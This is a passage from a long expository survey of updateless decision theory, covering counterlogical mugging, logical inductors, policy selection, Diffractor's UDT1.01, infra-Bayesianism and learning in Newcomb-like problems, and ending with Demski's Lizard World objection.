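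Demski had not yet constructed a theory that does this. Even if such a theory succeeded, an agent following it would not pay in counterfactual mugging, because the agent would still update on what it learns.

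## Should the agent also ignore what it learns about mathematics?

An updateless agent ignores its observations when it compares policies. But it also learns by thinking, and the result of a calculation is not an observation in Dai's sense, because it never arrives as an input. Dai's algorithm doesn't stop the mathematical intuition from using everything it has worked out so far, so the agent may still update on what it calculates.

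### A digit of pi in place of the coin

*Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (Nesov, 2009) replaces the coin toss with the parity of the 10,000th decimal digit of pi, where even stands for tails and odd for heads. The digit is 8, so Omega asks for the $100. This problem is now called counterlogical mugging.

Before the agent calculates the digit, it has no reason to favour odd over even, so the policy of paying is better by $4,950 on average, as it was with the coin. If the agent then calculates the digit and updates on the result, it refuses to pay, like an updateful agent that has seen the coin land tails. Choosing a whole policy, as UDT1.1 does, makes no difference if the agent has already calculated the digit.

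To pay, the agent has to compare policies using the probabilities it had before the calculation. But an agent that cannot yet tell whether the digit is even also lacks much other mathematical knowledge, and it may have to judge its policies for engineering or investment without that knowledge too.

The case for paying is again that an earlier self would want it. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* describes a variant, devised by Dai, in which an agent must write its decision algorithm now, while it cannot calculate the millionth digit of pi, but will be able to calculate it when the offer comes. If the agent now considers odd and even equally likely, it will probably want an algorithm that still pays after seeing a proof that the digit is even. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013), from a meeting at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the same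 point about a weak agent that writes the code of a stronger one. The notes add that the stronger agent should still calculate the digit if someone offers it an ordinary bet on it. A single policy can include both instructions because it can specify a different use for the result in each situation.

### What does Omega calculate?

If Omega uses a coin, it can find out what the agent would do on tails by running the agent on the input "tails". In the comments on Nesov's post, Dai asked what the corresponding test would be for a digit, and whether Nesov would also pay if Omega replaced the 10,000th digit of pi with the number 0. Omega would then have to work out what the agent would do if 0 were odd. Dai concluded that such questions have no objective answer, so the result depends on how someone happened to write Omega's code. The question does have an answer if Omega asks only what the agent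 would do if told that the digit is even. But one reader of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* objected that an agent that checked the digit for itself would discover the lie.

Nesov's answer was to edit the agent's program. If the digit is odd, Omega finds the routine that tests whether it is odd, replaces the routine's result with "even", and runs the rest of the program unchanged. Dai noticed that this gives the agent a more ordinary reason to pay. When its routine returns "even", the agent cannot tell whether the digit is even or Omega has edited the routine, so it is in much the same position as an agent that may be a simulation.

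The operation requires the agent's knowledge of the digit to be in one place. *Doubts about Updatelessness* argues that a sophisticated reasoner's knowledge would be spread across many calculations, some of them encrypted or built to detect tampering. Suppose two agents know that the digit is odd, but only one keeps that knowledge where Omega can find it. Omega edits that agent to believe the digit is even, so it refuses to pay. The other agent still knows the digit is odd, so it can agree to pay on "even" at no cost to itself, and it gets the reward. The post concludes that the problem is unfair because it rewards agents for how they think instead of what they choose.

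This is a strong objection to the example with pi, but the same trouble arises in a problem where nobody has to imagine false arithmetic. The objection therefore does not show that an agent can safely update on all its calculations.

### An agent that can simulate its predictor

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* credits this problem, "agent simulates predictor", to the computer scientist Gary Drescher. It is Newcomb's problem with a predictor that has less computing power than the agent. The agent can run the predictor's program in full. The predictor can't run the agent's program, but it understands the agent's decision procedure well enough to reason about it.

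1. The agent simulates the predictor and so learns whether the opaque box is full.
2. With the contents settled, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one, so the agent takes both.
3. The predictor can't carry out step 1, but it can work out that the agent will do so and will then reason as in step 2. It therefore leaves the opaque box empty.
4. The agent's simulation correctly shows an empty box, and the agent leaves with $1,000.

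An agent without enough computing power to finish the simulation could have treated the forecast as depending on its own choice, taken one box and received $1,000,000. Slepnev built a formal model in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor but the predictor has stronger axioms, so each can foresee what the other will do.

The agent receives no input before it decides, so ignoring its inputs does not help. It could still run the simulation if it first settled on taking one box whatever the simulation shows. This reasoning is short enough for the predictor to follow, so the box would be full. The agent would then be like someone who sees $1,000,000 in a transparent box and takes only that box, leaving the $1,000 behind.

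### A market in unproved sentences

Making "before the calculation" precise requires a theory of how sure a reasoner should be of mathematical statements it has not yet proved or refuted. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, introduces the subject by asking for the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi. Nobody can calculate it, but most people would give each possible digit a probability of about 10%. Standard probability theory does not allow this, because it gives every provable statement a probability of 1.

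*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to all the sentences of a formal language and improves them over time. It works like a market in which a share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. Each day a theorem prover outputs some new results. The traders are programs with limited running time that turn the history of prices into orders to buy and sell. The algorithm considers more and more traders, gives each a budget, and sets the day's prices so that their combined orders can make almost no profit, however the sentences not yet proved or disproved turn out. A market of this kind is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

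Suppose shares in sentences of the form "this distant digit of pi is 7" kept selling for 20 cents. If about a tenth of these digits are sevens, a simple program could keep making money by selling the shares. The price must therefore settle near 10 cents for digits that are still too hard to calculate, unless a quick method predicts them better. Once a digit can be calculated, the price of its share moves to $0 or $1.

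Logical inductors also assign probabilities to sentences about their own probabilities and about the outputs of long computations. This makes them a natural candidate for the mathematical intuition that Dai left unspecified. The probabilities they assign on an early day look like the state of ignorance from which an agent would agree to pay.

### Garrabrant's two obstacles

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) explains why an agent can't simply consult such a market and take the action with the highest expected utility. The first obstacle is that the agent never observes the results of actions it doesn't take. In the five-and-ten problem, suppose one trader starts with most of the market's money and bets that the $10 bill would be worth nothing if the agent took it. The price falls and the agent takes the $5. Because the bet was conditional on the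 agent taking the $10, it is void, and the trader gets its money back for the next round.

A reader suggested making the market always give each action some minimum probability. Another replied that the trader would still lose nothing unless the agent sometimes took the $10. If the agent chooses at random on a small fraction of rounds, it learns to take the $10 nearly always. But random choices mislead it when its payoff depends on a prediction of its action. Suppose it also receives $100 multiplied by the probability that the market gives to its taking the $5. An agent that reliably took the $5 would get about $105. The market can't foresee which way a random choice will go, so on those rounds the bonus is the same whichever bill the agent takes, and the $10 always looks better by $5. The agent therefore learns to take the $10 and loses the bonus.

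The second obstacle is that the agent has no way to be updateless about computations. Here the predictor is much more powerful than the agent and can foresee its random choices, but the agent knows one bit, b, that the predictor does not. If b is 1, the agent gets a large reward provided that the predictor expects it to take the $5 when b is 0. With a reward of $100, the two main policies give:

| Policy | b = 0 | b = 1 | Average |
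|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the $10 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Take the $5 if b = 0 and the $10 if b = 1 | $5 | $110 | $57.50 |

An agent that knows b takes the $10 every time. If b is 0, the forecast can't earn it anything. If b is 1, the agent has no control over what it would have done had b been 0. Before working out b, it would have wanted to commit to the second policy. Garrabrant compares this to people who refuse to answer questions even when they have no secret, so that their silence will reveal nothing when they do have one.

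A Bayesian agent could return to its prior for b and use it to choose a policy. A logical inductor has no such prior, because its later prices do not come from conditioning its earlier prices on the theorems announced in between. In *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors*, Garrabrant tried a version that is given no theorems and learns by conditioning on axioms. This version was uncertain about which axioms held, but not about the results of computations such as the digits of pi. Its traders are still programs that can calculate those digits, so its probabilities already reflect them.

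In *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* (2017), Demski asked whether solving the first obstacle would also solve the second. Under the proposal, the agent would consider what it would have achieved with a different strategy, which would require reliable logical counterfactuals.

### Choosing a policy early and acting on it later

Later that year, Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, offered an approximation that uses an early stage of the inductor in place of a prior:

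1. Run the inductor to an early stage m.
2. Consider a list of programs, each of which takes the prices at a later stage n and returns an action. Choose the program π with the highest expected utility according to the prices at stage m.
3. Run the inductor to stage n, give its prices to π, and take the action that π returns.

The agent still uses what it learns between the two stages, but only in the way it chose at stage m. In the counterlogical mugging, it learns to pay if the digit is too hard to calculate at stage m. In agent simulates predictor, it learns to take one box if the predictor has enough time to work out which program the agent will choose. Suppose the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95% sure the agent will take only that box. The agent can randomise, taking one box slightly more than 95% of the time, and expect about $1,000,050.

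If m, the stage at which the agent chooses its policy, is too late, the agent already knows what it would have done better to ignore. In Demski's example, a creator examines an agent's code and runs it only because the agent will predictably plant flowers. The agent loses utility by planting them, but prefers that to never having existed. It should plant them, but it will see this only if it chooses its policy before it knows that it exists. If its axioms or first sensory data already imply that it exists, no stage is early enough.

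If m is too early, the market's prices are nearly arbitrary, and a program chosen using them may be bad. Armstrong suggested that the agent could look for muggings at the start and decide at once how to respond. Demski answered that the agent's initial beliefs would be too poor to recognise a mugging. An earlier m protects the agent in more cases, including those where the digit is easy to calculate, but the agent's policies then take longer to become reasonable. If the digit becomes easy to calculate before the market's prices become sensible, no choice of m works.

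Demski called the method a "dirty trick" because it gives no guidance on how to choose m. The same post includes a sketched proof that an agent using the method refuses to cross in Troll Bridge, however early the stage. The agent also remains bound by a program it chose when it knew little, unless that program happens to let it reconsider.

In the comments, Richard Ngo proposed adding an even earlier stage that would decide how to use stage m. Martín Soto, who wrote a 2023 technical report on logically updateless decisions with Demski and Alex Appel, replied that adding stages gives more protection but also gives the most ignorant stage more influence. Soto considers the general problem unsolvable, because an agent would have to know which information to update on before it had thought about the question.

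### Where to draw the line

The simplest policy, which a LessWrong reader defended in a 2024 discussion with Soto, is to update on computations but not on observations. Such an agent can still cooperate in the kinds of Newcomb-like problems that occur in real life, and in the reader's view it never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly. It also has less reason to enter a commitment race, in which agents bind themselves before they have thought enough. It loses money in counterlogical muggings, but the reader expected these to be rare and thought the agent could sometimes protect itself in other ways, such as by building another agent that would pay.

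Soto's first objection was that no sharp line separates computations from observations, a point that goes back to the philosopher W. V. Quine's attack on the distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact. An agent can calculate a digit of pi or read it off a calculator's screen, and it learns the same thing either way. The reader replied that one can draw the line in how the agent is defined. The agent has a prior over universes and a channel through which observations arrive, and it updates on whatever it calculates internally. Another participant added that the two kinds of uncertainty differ in principle, because unlimited computing power would remove all doubt about a digit of pi but would not reveal how a coin had landed.

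These replies show that a designer can make an agent ignore what it observes but use what it calculates, though not that the agent would want this distinction. Such an agent would pay if it read "even" on a screen but refuse if it had done the sum. It does sometimes have a reason to avoid thinking, because if it expected a counterlogical mugging and could not bind itself to pay, it would do better not to calculate the digit.

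Soto also doubted that other agents would give up the advantages of ignoring what they calculate, and argued that bargaining often has the same structure as a counterlogical mugging. The reader did not see why it would matter if some agents behaved that way, and thought Soto's bargaining examples showed the dangers of ignoring one's calculations more than the benefits. Soto objected to the idea of binding oneself when necessary, because the agent would have to do so before it had thought much and might bind itself badly. The reader accepted that the agent would lose some value, but preferred this to the confusion of being updateless about logic.

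The opposite position is to update on neither observations nor mathematical facts. It appeals because it is consistent, since an agent that pays when a coin lands tails seems to have the same reason to pay when a digit is even. Yudkowsky replied to Soto that such an agent need not fear or avoid learning, because it can respond to what it learns in the way its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said the earlier self must still decide which discoveries may influence which later actions, and could decide wrongly.

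The agent must also calculate to compare its policies, and the results affect which one it chooses. It could plan its responses to those results too, but the plan would be much larger and would require still more calculation to evaluate. So the agent has to start by taking some mathematics as given. In *Coherent Care*, Demski counts the question of which mathematical truths the prior should contain among the main philosophical problems for UDT's supporters. The tiling theorems avoid the question by assuming that the agent already knows every logical truth. *Tiling Without Omniscience* tries to replace that assumption with a single condition on the agent's inductor.

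A third group would decide case by case. In Soto's easy example, an agent knows that a digit of pi will be useful only on a quiz show, so it can commit to using the digit there and ignoring it everywhere else. Usually, though, an agent can't foresee where a discovery will matter. Learning everything first and then deciding what to use does not help, because that decision would depend on everything the agent had learned. Demski suggested following human intuitions about what to ignore. An agent might hand control to beings we do not think exist if it ignores too much, or miss chances to cooperate if it ignores too little.

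*Doubts about Updatelessness* offers a more definite rule, which is to update on everything that stays the same in the predictor's hypothetical and then choose a policy. Suppose paying costs $1 on tails and earns $2 on heads. Before the toss, the agent may look at a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The probability of heads is 75% if the bit is 1 and 25% if it is 0. Always paying is worth 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50. Paying only if the bit is 1 is worth 0.5 × (0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1) = $0.625, so the agent should look at the bit.

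This holds only if Omega, after heads, asks what the agent would have done on tails with the bit's actual value. If Omega imagines tails with a bit of 0, an agent that pays only when the bit is 1 never collects the $2, so the agent should choose its policy without looking at the bit. The post proves that looking never hurts when the predictor holds the information fixed, but the proof uses ordinary probabilities and does not strictly cover logical inductors. To follow the rule, an agent must also know what its predictor holds fixed, and it may be unable to find out without doing some of the calculations it would have been better off ignoring.

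## Can the search over policies be made feasible?

An agent that has settled what information to ignore still has to find the best policy. UDT1.1 does this by comparing every possible policy. In 2024 a pseudonymous researcher, Diffractor, began a series of posts, *UDT1.01*, to look for a method that an agent with limited computing power could run. The method stays close to UDT1.0 and picks one action at a time.

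### Counting the policies

In Diffractor's setting, the agent receives n observations in turn, each from a finite set. The possible sequences form a tree that starts from the empty sequence and branches with each observation. The agent acts at every node except the leaves, so a policy π assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every sequence shorter than n. A utility function gives each complete sequence a value between 0 and 1.

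An environment e takes a policy and a node and returns probabilities for the next observation. Because e depends on the whole policy, what happens at one node can depend on what the agent would do at nodes it never reaches, which is how the setting represents predictors.

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions at each of n steps and receives one of two possible observations between steps. It then has 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1 decision nodes. Each node doubles the number of deterministic policies, so there are 2^(2ⁿ − 1) of them.

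| Depth of tree | Nodes where the agent acts | Policies |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 2⁷ = 128 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 2¹⁰²³, or about 9 × 10³⁰⁷ |

A full description of the environment is longer still, because it includes a probability for every pair of node and policy, or 7 × 128 = 896 numbers at depth 3. Diffractor points out that UDT1.1 has all of this information in its prior, and that the theory does not explain where it comes from.

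### An environment that rewards a single policy

No shortcut works in every environment. For any policy, there is a perverse environment that gives the best outcome to an agent with exactly that policy and the worst outcome to every other agent. At depth 3 there are 128 such environments, one for each policy. An agent that considers them all equally likely expects a utility of 1/128 from every policy, so its prior gives it no reason to prefer one policy over another.

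Trial and error hardly helps, because a failure rules out only one policy and doesn't indicate which of the others is right. At depth 10, an agent that had tested a billion policies a second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10²⁷.

Diffractor compares this to the "no free lunch" theorem in learning theory, the result that no learning method does well on every possible problem. If any rule at all might govern the data, a learner can't infer anything about new cases from the ones it has seen. Learning works in practice because real problems come from a much smaller class. Diffractor thinks research on UDT stalled because researchers tried to handle all environments at once.

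### Improving one action at a time

Diffractor therefore restricts the environments and accepts a policy that may not be the best. The restriction, called local affineness, requires the probability of the next observation at each node to equal a constant plus a weighted sum of the probabilities in the agent's policy. If the weight for another node is 0.03, switching the action at that node changes this probability by three percentage points, whatever the agent does elsewhere. Describing an environment then takes 7 × 8 = 56 numbers at depth 3 and about a million at depth 10.

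The absolute value of a weight measures one node's influence on another. A probability has to stay between 0 and 1 whatever the policy, so the influences on any one node can add up to at most 1. This rules out the perverse environments. In one of those, changing any one of the winning policy's seven actions would turn certain success into certain failure, so the influences would add up to 7.

The same limit eases the worry that an updateless agent will remain bound forever by plans it made when it knew very little. As a rough guide, the agent chooses its action at a node for its effect on the start of the tree if the node's influence there exceeds the prior probability of reaching the node. Each such node's probability is less than its influence, and the influences add up to at most 1, so the agent passes through at most one such node on average. An agent whose history seemed very unlikely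 from the prior may still keep deferring to its early plans. For example, any particular sequence of ten fair coin tosses has a probability of about 0.1%, so even a slight influence on the start of the tree would exceed it.

If an environment breaks the restriction, Diffractor would approximate the environment near the policy the agent expects to follow, using the slopes at that policy as weights. Farther from that policy, the approximation can produce "probabilities" below 0 or above 1, and the limit on total influence no longer holds.

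Nor does local affineness make the agent's choices independent of one another. The probability of a complete sequence is a product of several probabilities, each of which may depend on the policy. Diffractor illustrates this with the Surprise Game. The agent can take a safe 0.5 or fight a monster, which is worth 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if it is prepared. The monster is prepared with probability p, the same as the probability that the agent fights. The policy is worth

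0.5 × (1 − p) + p × (1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p²

which is largest at p = 1/4, where it equals 9/16.

Diffractor's agent looks for an improvement near its current policy. It estimates its likely action in each situation, works out which action it would be better to take slightly more often, and takes that action outright. In the Surprise Game, the slope of expected utility is 0.5 − 2p, where p is the probability that the agent fights. The agent therefore fights if it expects to fight less than a quarter of the time, and otherwise plays safe. If it forecasts its own behaviour well, its estimate of p will stay near 1/4, and it will fight in about a quarter of its games.

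The method can also settle on the wrong policy, as UDT1.0 can. One example is the game in which the agent chooses between $10 and $20 and gets nothing if its choices after heads and tails differ. After seeing heads, the agent chooses $20 only if it thinks the probability that it would choose $20 after tails is above one third, and the same holds with heads and tails swapped. If its estimate starts at 5% in both cases, it chooses $10 in both. The estimates then fall further and the agent settles on $10, whereas UDT1.1 would choose $20. The game satisfies local affineness, so that restriction does not rule out this kind of failure.

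Diffractor accepts this risk, and expects the method to do well in practice because a policy can improve in so many directions. Training a neural network works similarly and seldom gets badly stuck. The analogy is only suggestive. An agent that played a thousand unrelated copies of the two-prize game would have two thousand probabilities to adjust, but changing those in one copy would not help it escape the trap in another.

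### Effects on the future, the past and other branches

To find the best small improvement, the agent adds up the effects of an action throughout the tree. Diffractor sorts these into three kinds:

- **Causal effects** are on what happens next. After tails in counterfactual mugging, paying costs the agent $100.
- **Retrocausal effects** are on whether the agent reached its present situation at all. A hitchhiker who is willing to pay in the city is more likely to have been driven there.
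- **Acausal effects** are cross-branch effects, like that of paying after tails on the prize after heads.

The agent may have different beliefs about these effects at different times. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, the fourth post in the series, proposes that for each effect the agent should use the beliefs of its most recent self that could still have made a commitment and had not yet seen how things turned out. For causal effects, that is the present self. For acausal effects, it is the last self that did not know which branch it was in, such as the agent just before the coin toss. A later self would consider the matter settled, while a much earlier one would prefer to wait until it knew more before committing. The agent does not use the beliefs of selves in other branches, because those selves are not in its past and could never have committed it to anything.

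These earlier beliefs add to the calculation but don't determine the result, because causal effects far larger than the earlier self expected can outweigh the promise. In the post's example, a promise made with one life at stake need not hold when the whole world is at stake.

A fourth term appeared when Diffractor worked out the mathematics. It corrects for cases in which an earlier self expects its later self to misjudge the value of an action, perhaps because committing early can itself affect the outcome. Deciding later is usually better. If one of two actions is worth 1 and the other nothing, and a coin toss settles which, then choosing before the toss is worth 0.5 on average and choosing after seeing the result is worth 1. The argument for waiting assumes that, by the agent's present estimate, an action is worth at least as much if the agent chooses it later. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*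 calls this the most dubious step. The assumption fails against a simple-minded opponent that can see the agent's commitments now but cannot foresee its later decisions.

### Observations the agent cannot plan for

The agent also learns from the calculations it makes to choose a policy, and it cannot plan a response to every result in advance. Diffractor calls such results unplanned observations, as opposed to plannable ones, for which the agent can write down a response beforehand. An example is the result it gets when it calculates how its conduct in wartime affects the chance of war.

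UDT1.01 accepts that some observations will be unplanned and aims for a weaker guarantee. Given any rule for which algorithm to run at each node, the agent estimates that running UDT1.01 slightly more often at any node would improve the rule at least as much as doing the same with any other algorithm. Diffractor offers an analogy: if adding salt were the best small change to any meal, the best meal would be a block of salt. By the same reasoning, the best rule would be to run UDT1.01 at every node.

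The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because UDT1.01's recommendation depends on what the agent expects itself to do. In the game with the two prizes, it recommends asking for whichever prize the agent already expects to ask for. That is the best small change from what the agent expects to do, but an agent that expects to ask for $10 gets $10 less than it could have.

Diffractor describes the assumptions behind the result as worryingly strong. Logical induction, the obvious source for the estimates, could not provide them without further work. The fifth post was to take a step towards using it by explaining how a logical inductor can hold implicit beliefs about a very large set of possibilities. By November 2024, the index of *UDT1.01* listed five of ten planned posts, and the algorithm was due in the eighth.

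The fourth post also proposes that the agent estimate only how each action affects overall expected utility, instead of tracking its effect on every node. A person may know that keeping secrets generally serves her well without knowing in which situations it helps. This reduces the million numbers at depth 10 to on the order of a thousand, but the count still grows exponentially with depth. Grouping similar situations could reduce it further, although Diffractor knew of no principled way to group them.

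### Planning for the worst case

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory developed by the researcher Vanessa Kosoy, starts from agents that are too small to model their whole world. Such an agent works with a set of environments, Ψ, instead of a single probability distribution. It chooses the policy π that maximises

min over e in Ψ of the expected utility of π in e

Each environment in the set responds only to the actions the agent takes, but which environment is worst can depend on the agent's entire policy, so the theory can represent a predictor.

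In Newcomb's problem, the set would contain one environment with a full box and another with an empty one. That set alone would not make the agent take one box, because the worst case is an empty box whatever it does. The theory also has to exclude cases in which the forecast is wrong. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* (2020) does so with Nirvana, an infinite reward for proving a forecast wrong, which lets an agent that considers only the worst case ignore those cases. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* instead treats a false forecast as a contradiction. Once the agent contradicts the forecast, the branch loses its probability and adds nothing to the expected loss.

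The later post works through counterfactual mugging with losses scaled from 0 (winning $10,000) to 1 (paying $100), so breaking even is a loss of 0.99.

| | Omega forecasts payment | Omega forecasts refusal | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent pays on tails** | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | 0.5 × 0.99 + 0 = 0.495 | 0.50 |
| **Agent refuses on tails** | 0.5 × 0 + 0 = 0 | 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.99 | 0.99 |

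The first term in each sum is for the heads branch and the second is for the tails branch. A plain 0 as the second term means that the agent has contradicted the tails branch. Paying has the smaller worst-case loss, so the agent pays. The same method leads it to take one box in Newcomb's problem and to refuse to pay in XOR blackmail.

The agent still reaches this answer after updating on seeing tails. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* explains that an infra-Bayesian update keeps the probability of arriving at the present situation, the environment from there on, and the expected utility from the branches in which the agent did not arrive. An ordinary Bayesian update keeps only the second. To calculate the other two, the agent must know what its policy does in those branches.

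On the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy said that infra-Bayesianism "basically solves all the paradoxes" of this kind. Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes is an exception if the predictor never errs. If the predictor forecasts that the agent would take both boxes on seeing the million, it leaves the second box empty, so the agent can never prove the forecast wrong. The worst case is then $1,000 whatever the agent would have done with a full box, so the agent has no reason to prefer the policy that would earn $1,000,000.

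A little noise removes the problem if the agent plays many times. Suppose the box is full by accident in 1% of the rounds for which the predictor forecasts two-boxing, and the agent always takes one box when it sees the million. If the predictor falsely forecasts two-boxing in all of 1,000 rounds, the probability that it is never contradicted is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. The predictor does the most damage by making the false forecast in about 100 of the rounds, which produces an average loss of about 0.04. An agent that always takes both boxes has a worst-case loss of 0.99.

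Kosoy has argued in forum discussions that agents should not be expected to succeed in the version without noise. A learning agent has to discard a hypothesis when it observes something the hypothesis rules out, so it cannot also follow the plan that hypothesis prescribes for that observation. UDT has no such limit, because a policy covers every observation, including those with a prior probability of zero. A critic replied that a good learning agent should be able to do both, and that excluding false forecasts by hand assumes the answer it is meant to produce. Kosoy thinks there is probably a theorem showing that no learning agent can do both, but has not proved one.

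Infra-Bayesianism changes how the agent evaluates policies but doesn't greatly reduce the computation needed to search for one. In *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*, each state of the world includes the whole policy the predictor has forecast. A problem with two observations, two actions and a depth of 3 therefore has 128 × 7 = 896 states, which equals the count of numbers in Diffractor's unrestricted table.

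### Learning by trial and error

An agent might avoid the search by learning from experience which actions work best. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when standard learning algorithms try this in an environment that responds to their policies. Its practical example is a self-driving car that randomly varies its driving style from day to day during a trial. Careful driving may look best in the trial because other drivers can't tell which style to expect. If the car then always drives carefully, they learn this and start to cut it off.

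They studied value-based programs, which keep an estimate of each action's reward in each state. These programs usually take the action with the highest estimate and occasionally explore the others. The main theorem concerns programs that explore less and less, and whose estimates become accurate if their policy converges. If such a program's policy does converge, the policy it converges to is ratifiable, which means that in every state the program keeps visiting, each action it takes has the highest expected reward, given that it follows that policy.

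This is bad news in their version of Newcomb's problem. The opaque box holds 10 with probability p, which is the probability that the agent's policy takes one box, and taking both boxes always adds 5. The policy as a whole is worth

10p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 5p

so always taking one box is best, at 10. But for any fixed p, two boxes pay 5 more than one. The only ratifiable policy is always to take both, which is worth 5 and is the worst policy available. UDT1.01's improvement step would include what the program leaves out. Taking one box slightly more often loses 5 per unit of probability directly and gains 10 through the forecast, so the agent would move towards one box.

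The result depends on what the predictor forecasts. If the predictor foresees each action and the agent can't randomise unpredictably, the reward depends on the action alone, and the agent can discover that one box pays more. The theorem also assumes that the agent tries every action infinitely often. If it stops exploring, Bell and colleagues can prove only that all the actions it continues to take are equally good, so it could settle on one box.

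Some programs never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, a person must choose between two cities, and Death waits in the one he expects her to choose. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose each city half the time. A program that nearly always takes its top-rated action cannot do this, so its policy never converges. Convergence is often possible for a program that spreads its choices more smoothly among closely rated actions. In simulations of an uneven version of the problem, such a program reliably found the best policy if it reduced its randomness slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also constructed a problem with three actions in which even this kind of program moves away from the only ratifiable policy.

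They suggest several extensions, including programs that adjust their policies directly and programs with imperfect memory. Kosoy claims a stronger guarantee for infra-Bayesian learners, which provably approach the best possible reward in repeated problems of this kind, as long as nothing depends on what they would do in situations of probability zero. However, Kosoy had found no efficient algorithm that achieves this guarantee in general. Even without predictors, planning in a world that the agent only partly observes is PSPACE-hard, and so probably infeasible in large problems.

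Another approach is to learn the value of whole policies instead of single actions. According to Bell and colleagues, earlier work usually finds that such learners converge to the best policy they consider. In Newcomb's problem, a learner that tried "always take one box" and "always take both" would soon learn that the first earns twice as much. But the learner has to try each policy to learn its value, and at depth 10 there are 2¹⁰²³ policies.

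## Can an updateless agent learn about the world and about its own values?

An updateless agent ranks policies by its prior, no matter how it searches for them, and nothing it observes later changes that ranking. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* argues that this can keep the agent from learning what situation it is in. It starts with a counterfactual mugging that never ends.

### The same coin every week

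The coin has landed tails, and the agent pays Omega $100. Omega then returns every week, forever, to ask for another $100 because of the same toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have brought the agent $10,000 each week that the agent would have paid on tails.

UDT pays forever because, judged from the prior, every weekly payment is as good a bargain as the first. After fifty years on tails, the agent has paid about $260,000, and it would have collected about $26 million if the coin had landed heads. Demski assumes that every dollar is worth the same to the agent and that it can afford the payments. He also discounts later money, which keeps the totals finite.

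Demski suspected that many people who would happily pay at first would feel like fools by the hundredth week, especially if Omega used a digit of pi instead of a coin. Several readers did not share this doubt. One compared the case to a single mugging in which Omega asks for a recurring payment, and another pointed out that the agent learns nothing relevant between visits. Demski later accepted that the example mainly persuades people who already share his worry.

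### When evidence changes what the agent does

Dai's urn showed that an updateless agent can respond to evidence. In a mugging, whether it should respond depends on what the predictor holds fixed, as with the bit the agent could look at before the toss. Demski and colleagues give an example using a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely. Omega lets the agent watch some practice tosses, then tosses the coin once more. On tails, Omega asks the agent for $10. On heads, Omega may pay the agent $100, depending on what it predicts the agent would have done on tails.

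Suppose Omega considers only what the agent would have done after the practice tosses it actually saw. The best policy then uses those tosses to estimate the bias, and pays if the probability of tails is below 10/11. If n practice tosses have all landed tails, the probability that the next toss will also land tails is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten tails in a row this is 11/12, so the agent refuses to pay.

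Now suppose Omega pays the $100 with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying, averaged over every run of practice tosses it might have seen. For any given run, being willing to pay earns 0.5 × $100 = $50 and costs at most $10, both multiplied by the probability of that run. The agent therefore pays no matter what it has seen, even after a thousand tails.

Demski and colleagues conclude that when cross-branch effects are negligible, UDT behaves updatefully "unless it thinks it has a good reason not to". But that reason comes from the prior, and Demski worries that the prior may contain many bad reasons.

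### Lizard World

Anyone who says that UDT pays in counterfactual mugging is assuming that nothing else in the agent's prior affects the decision. Demski shows how strong this assumption is with an agent whose prior gives a 50% chance to living on Earth and a 50% chance to living in Lizard World. The lizards value updateful behaviour for its own sake, and they richly reward any agent whose policy is updateful everywhere, including on Earth. They excuse choices that the agent makes to win their reward, because giving up money on Earth to gain something in another branch is itself updateless.

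The agent finds itself on Earth, sees no lizards, and meets Omega. Paying would lose it the lizards' reward in the other branch. If that reward exceeds what the policy of paying gains on Earth, UDT refuses to pay.

Lizard World does not have to be likely. Suppose its prior probability is one in a million and the policy of paying gains $4,950 in expectation on Earth. With R as the lizards' reward, refusing is better when

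0.000001 × R > 0.999999 × $4,950

which holds once R exceeds about $4.95 billion. Different lizards could make different demands. If they rewarded agents that burn $100 on Earth, and their world was again one in a million, a reward of just over $100 million would be enough.

An updateful agent on Earth would ignore these lizards, because its observations are strong evidence that it is not in their world. If those observations made Lizard World a million times less likely, the reward needed to sway the agent would be a million times larger. For an updateless agent, the reward needed stays the same however long it lives on Earth.

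One reader objected that Lizard Worlds might cancel out, since for each one that rewards an action there could be another that punishes it. Demski conceded that he had overstated the problem but doubted that the cancellation would be complete. It would have to be nearly complete to make much difference. If lizards who reward refusal had a probability of 1 in a million, and lizards who punish it by the same amount 0.9 in a million, the threshold would rise only tenfold, to about $49.5 billion.

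### Broad priors and unbounded rewards

A designer could leave Lizard World out of the prior, but an agent that has to find out what kind of world it is in needs a prior broad enough to include the actual world, and the designer may not know in advance which possibilities to leave out. The standard example of a broad prior is the Solomonoff prior, which gives some probability to every world that a computer program could generate and favours those with short programs. Each extra bit in a program's length roughly halves the world's probability, so twenty extra bits make it about a million times less likely, while a few more symbols in a program can make a reward vastly larger.

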